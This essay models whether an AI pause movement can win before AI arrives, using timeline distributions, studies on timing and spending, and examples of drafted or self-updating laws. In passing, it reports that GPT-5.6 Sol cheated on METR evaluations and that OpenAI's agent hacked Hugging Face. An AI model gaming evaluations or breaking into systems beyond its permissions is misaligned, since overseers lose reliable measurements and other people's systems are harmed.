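M is the median movement time in years, so the movement is equally likely to need more time or less, and A is the median available time. The natural logarithm (ln) of their ratio is zero when the two are equal and negative when the movement looks too slow. The log-spreads, 0.6 for movement time and 0.9 for available time, measure the uncertainty in each. With a median of 25 years, a log-spread of 0.6 gives about a two in three chance that the movement takes between 14 and 46 years. The square root combines the two uncertainties and comes to about 1.08. Φ (phi) gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given point, so Φ(0) is 50 percent.

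If M is 25 and A is 5, ln(5/25) is −1.61. Dividing by 1.08 gives −1.49, and about 7 percent of a bell curve lies below that point.

| Median movement time | Median available time | Chance of winning in time | Chance if the two are correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 5 years | 7% | 2% |
| 25 years | 21 years | 44% | 41% |
| 5 years | 5 years | 50% | 50% |
| 5 years | 21 years | 91% | 96% |

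The ten American victories that Foster and colleagues studied took an average of twenty-five years, and the landmine campaign took roughly five by the dates usually given for it. The superforecasters' median in the Forecasting Research Institute's poll is 2047, twenty-one years from now. People who think AI will soon automate AI research expect something closer to five years.

People who think movements are too slow assume something like the first row. PauseAI hopes for the third, in which a policy window lets a prepared movement win quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, which puts them near the second row or beyond it. All of them could accept the formula and disagree only about its inputs.

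The results depend on the spreads as well as the medians. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord forecasts when AI will both be powerful enough to take over the world if its goals were wrong and have doubled the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, but his 80 percent range runs from 3 to 100 years. That range implies a log-spread of about 1.4 instead of 0.9. Using 1.4 in the formula raises the first row from 7 to 14 percent and lowers the last from 91 to 83 percent. Someone who is very sure that movements are too slow must therefore also be fairly sure about when AI will reach this point.

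### What the model leaves out

Today's campaign groups have already used about three years of their movement time. Subtracting three years from the median raises the first row only to about 9 percent, but raises the third from 50 to 80 percent. The increase in the third row is too generous, because a campaign that is still far from winning after three years may not be a quick one.

The formula also assumes that every movement wins eventually. Foster and colleagues looked only at winners, but about half the groups in Gamson's sample gained nothing. If half of all campaigns never win, every chance in the table halves, and the highest falls to about 45 percent.

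The model assigns no value to partial wins, but a movement that fails to get a pause might still get reporting rules or whistleblower protections. These could give officials earlier warning and so make a later pause easier to win.

Independence is probably the least realistic assumption, since PauseAI UK expects AI progress itself to bring in recruits. If it does, the movement will tend to progress faster when AI does. A moderate correlation of 0.5 changes the square root to √(0.6² + 0.9² − 2 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9), or about 0.79, and lowers the first row from 7 percent to 2 percent.

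When the medians are 25 and 5, the movement can win only if it is unusually quick while AI is unusually slow, and the correlation makes that combination rarer. This is surprising, because a link between AI progress and public alarm ought to help campaigners. The correlation helps only in the last row, where the movement was already likely to win and a slow movement is now less likely to coincide with fast AI progress.

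Those figures keep the medians fixed, but faster AI progress could shorten both. It would improve a movement's chance of winning in time only if it shortened movement time by a larger proportion than available time. Suppose rapid progress cuts the median available time from 21 years to 10, and public alarm cuts the median movement time from 25 years to 20. The movement would typically win five years sooner, but its chance of winning in time would fall from 44 to 26 percent. To keep the 44 percent chance, it would need a median movement time of about 12 years.

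### Which work has to come early

Ord first wrote about this kind of uncertainty in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), where he asked when people should do different kinds of work against risks that threaten humanity's survival or its whole future. He argued that people are nearsighted about time, so somebody who spends a decade on a distant danger may later find that they chose the wrong danger or the wrong part of it, or that others would have done the work anyway. They can choose their work better if they wait until the problem is closer.

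Other kinds of work lose value if people put them off. One is what Ord calls course setting, because a group heading in the wrong direction should find out soon. Training and better organisation bring benefits for longer if they come first, and so does recruitment, because new members can recruit others. Ord thought an early hour of movement building could well produce a hundred hours of work later. Some projects also have stages that people must finish in order, like the storeys of a skyscraper.

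By this reasoning, an AI campaign would choose its main demand and teach volunteers to organise early on, and could choose the exact compute limit later. Ord was least sure about work done in stages, since the business examples he knew suggested starting only a couple of years ahead. Legislation may need a longer lead, since more than five years passed between the European Commission's first draft of the AI Act and the date the Commission could enforce the rules for general-purpose models.

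Ord counted advocates, like money, as a resource that a cause can later apply to whatever turns out to matter. Leicht argues that movements can't be redirected this way, because members judge their leaders by the demand they joined to support. Ord's argument for early recruitment is therefore strongest if campaigners recruit people to a broad aim, such as keeping AI under human control, and tell them from the start that the specific demands will change.

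Ord also wrote when he expected most of the risk from AI to be 25 to 35 years away. His newer median forecast leaves about 12 years. Recruitment that doubles every four years would double six to nine times under the old forecast, but only about three times under the new one.

### Why early dates may deserve extra weight

A student who doesn't know whether an exam is tomorrow or next month should probably study tonight, even if next month is more likely. An hour of study tonight may be a large part of the student's total preparation if the exam is tomorrow, but only one hour of many if it is next month.

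In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) applied this reasoning to AI. He assumed that nobody knows how hard the safety problem is, and so each doubling of the total work adds about the same amount to the chance of solving it. An extra year of work then does ten times as much good when added to 10 years as when added to 100. If AI comes soon, people will have had less time to work on the problem, so each person's work matters more.

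He compared work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at AI arriving in the 50 years after that. The value of the first relative to the second is the product of three ratios:

- how likely the early date is compared with the later one
- how well people today can aim work at each
- how much total work the later problem will receive compared with the early one

Estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had medians of 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so extra work on the early problem was worth about three times as much, even though the early date was less than a quarter as likely.

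Cotton-Barratt's second model made the opposite assumption about growth, that extra work today permanently raises the total by the same percentage. The result then depends on how much work people have already done, not on how much is still to come. On the median estimates, work aimed at the later date was worth about 1.5 times as much as work aimed at the early one. He thought the truth was somewhere between the two models and tentatively concluded that people should pay more attention to early dates. He was right to be cautious, since the medians came from five to eight people. Combining their lowest estimates in the first model gives about 0.1, and combining the highest gives more than 150.

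Ord accepted the argument and added a note about it to his essay. But the argument relies on early effort achieving more than later effort, and movements may not work that way. In the naming experiment by Centola and colleagues, minorities below a critical size achieved almost nothing. If a campaign needs a critical mass that it can't reach in five years, extra effort aimed at a five-year deadline is wasted.

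The race model shows a similar effect. If better organising cuts movement time by a fifth, the campaign's chance of winning in time rises by about 3 percentage points in the first row of the table, about 8 in the second and third, and about 3 in the last, where it would probably have won anyway. Extra effort matters most when the race is close. A campaign that expects to need 25 years should therefore give extra weight to futures in which AI progresses slowly, and one that could win in five years should give extra weight to those in which it progresses quickly.

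Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) concludes that people who can start useful work immediately have the most influence on reducing the risk of an AI takeover if AI research becomes fully automated near the short end of a 2-to-10-year range. Donors have more influence near the long end, because new organisations need time to absorb large sums. An experienced lobbyist and a donor could therefore reasonably plan for different dates while supporting the same campaign.

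### How a campaign might spend a fixed budget

Suppose a campaign for a pause has $1 million and expects no more. It could recruit and train members over many years, or keep a small team ready to respond to a crisis. It could also pay lawyers to draft a law, or lobby for a rule that officials can update without a new law.

The number of years each investment in the table takes to become useful is an assumption. Each percentage is the chance that at least that many years are left, based on the same distribution of available time as before.

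| Investment | Years until useful | Chance of being ready if the median is 5 years | Chance if the median is 21 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-drafted law | 1 | 96% | Over 99% |
| Rapid-response capacity | 2 | 85% | Over 99% |
| Self-updating rule | 3 | 71% | 98% |
| Long-term base-building | 10 | 22% | 80% |

An investment's value also depends on how much good it does if it is ready in time. If the median timeline is five years, base-building is still better than a rapid-response team if it would do more than about four times as much good when ready in time. Ord makes this point about books. He thinks there is a one in five chance of transformative AI within five years, so a book that takes five years to have an effect keeps 80 percent of its expected value. He guesses that someone whose best option takes 5 to 10 years to have an effect should stick with it about half the time.

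Base-building can plausibly do four times as much good because it compounds. Forethought reports that the effective altruism community has grown by 10 to 25 percent a year. At 20 percent, each member today becomes about 2.5 after five years and 46 after twenty-one. Such growth may not last two decades, and Ord expected recruitment to level off once a movement had found the people most naturally interested in it. He also warned that growing too fast can change a movement's values or make it collapse.

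The benefit of rapid-response capacity depends on getting a warning. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, modelled a donor who wants AGI to go well and doesn't know when it will arrive. In one version, the donor gets six months' warning and spends 10 percent of the remaining money on last-minute work. That raised the chance of success by 36 percent, for example from 20 percent to about 27 percent. With a year's warning and 20 percent of the money, the increase was 56 percent.

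Cook and Corlouer assume that the donor learns from the alarm exactly when AGI will arrive, but real warnings are ambiguous. PauseAI's alert about Mythos had no reported effect on policy, and few people came to Stop the AI Race's rally after Coxon's resignation. A response team also needs people to call on, so it works poorly without some base-building first. The money set aside for a crisis could meanwhile pay to train volunteers to write to legislators in quiet months.

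### Laws drafted before anyone wants them

In the 2008 financial crisis, a plan for rescuing the banks was ready before there was an opportunity to use it. According to Bank Director's *Break the Glass*, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson visited the chairman of the Federal Reserve that April with Phillip Swagel and Neel Kashkari, the two advisers who had written it. They named the plan after the glass over a fire alarm because they meant it only for an emergency.

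Lehman Brothers failed five months later. According to *An Assessment of TARP Assistance to Financial Institutions* (Calomiris and Khan, 2015), Congress took about three weeks to approve a $700 billion rescue. The bill failed to pass at first, on September 29, and the fall in share prices that followed reduced some of the opposition. President Bush signed it on October 3. Ten days later the Treasury announced that it would invest directly in banks, although it had requested the money to buy assets the banks could not sell. Paulson's staff could change course quickly partly because they had studied more than one option.

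A draft can also outlast the government that ordered it. Swagel (2009) recalls that in October 2007 the Treasury developed a proposal to help people avoid foreclosure. The Obama administration refined it and put it into effect in March 2009.

People already working for the government wrote these plans, so the case supports Leicht's preference for insiders. A campaign would have to find an official willing to take up its draft. But drafting takes little work, and several campaigns could share one text. They should probably prepare more than one version of a pause bill, since nobody knows whether the crisis that makes it possible will involve hacking, a biological weapon or an AI system that escapes control.

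Draft bills become outdated if they depend on a fixed number. California's vetoed 2024 bill would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock (2026) point out in *Radical Optionality* that a few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base of a leading model. If the bill had become law, legislators would have needed another bill to correct the cutoff.

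### Rules that update themselves

Winter and Bullock recommend letting an agency decide which models count as frontier, because an agency can change its definition faster than a legislature can amend a law. They would spend heavily on government expertise now but avoid strict rules until officials know more. They oppose a treaty against frontier development and think it has no realistic chance soon, but they argue that people who want one should support these preparations anyway. This is fair, because a pause would need the same inspectors and information.

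The European Commission has been slow to use its power to change the AI Act's compute threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that many people considered it outdated by July 2025. France and Germany wanted it raised to spare their own companies. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to a change in April 2026, although tens of models were about to cross the threshold. California's law is weaker still because it provides only for advice to the legislature. The first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025).

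A law could avoid delays in updating its compute threshold by changing it automatically unless officials intervene. Its drafters would first have to decide whether the threshold should rise or fall, since cheaper chips are a reason to raise it and better training methods are a reason to lower it. A pause campaign would care more about better training methods.

Winter and Bullock also suggest if-then rules, which take effect only when a stated event occurs. Legislators might agree today to halt larger training runs if an AI system proves able to do AI research without people, even if they disagree about when that will happen. But somebody has to judge whether the event has occurred. METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was well below or well above 100 hours depending on how METR counted cheating, so a rule set to take effect at 100 hours would probably have led to a lawsuit over whether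 it applied.

Even a rule that is ready on time needs people to enforce it. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reported that the Commission would gain the power to demand access to frontier models on August 2, days after OpenAI's agent hacked Hugging Face. The timing was lucky for the regulators, but their evaluation unit had 36 staff. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) adds that lawmakers had by then approved the delay to the high-risk rules, and that the rules for systems built into regulated products will not apply until August 2028.

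### What holds up under both deadlines

Drafting a law is worth doing whether five years are left or twenty-one, as long as someone keeps the text up to date. Returns diminish quickly, though, since a second team of lawyers adds much less than the first. Both points also apply to a small response team. The hypothetical campaign could fund both first, then put most of its remaining money into building its membership in ways that are useful early. A local group that meets its legislator this year while recruiting next year's members is worth having on either deadline, whereas a programme that trains students for ten years before they do anything is worth having only on the longer one.

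The plan should also include lobbying for self-updating rules, though a campaign with $1 million would probably have to join a coalition to win them. The agency enforcing these rules would gather evidence and hire inspectors while campaigners built support for stricter limits.

In a comment on *Broad Timelines*, the researcher Greenblatt argued that work aimed at short deadlines usually stays useful if there turns out to be more time, and that this is less true of long-term work if time turns out to be short. He put the chance of fully automated AI research within five years at about half. Draft laws and trained volunteers should stay useful if there is more time. Ord expects a later AI transition to involve different leaders and perhaps different companies, so campaigns built around one politician or company are much less likely to stay useful.

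### Where speed costs durability

The fastest measures usually need the fewest people to agree, so fewer people have to change their minds to undo them. Biden's executive order let officials propose a permanent reporting rule without waiting for Congress. Winter and Bullock estimate that the rule would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months, and none of the companies objected to the basic idea. The government still abandoned the rule after Trump revoked the order.

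Self-updating rules have the same weakness, since the agency can also loosen them. Independence from the president would help, but a reader of a shorter essay by Bullock (2026) pointed out that the Supreme Court had just weakened that independence. In June 2026 the court ruled that the president can fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. A campaign could ask for a limit that the agency may tighten alone but may loosen only with a vote in Congress. Such a law would take longer to pass because companies would fight it harder.

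The value of a durable policy also depends on how much time is left. If AI will pass the point of no return in about five years, an executive order that lasts four covers most of that period, and campaigners lose little by accepting it. If twenty-one years are left, the same order expires with most of the danger still ahead, and it may have used up the policy window. A campaign that accepts a quick order should draft the permanent law and line up supporters in Congress before the president signs.
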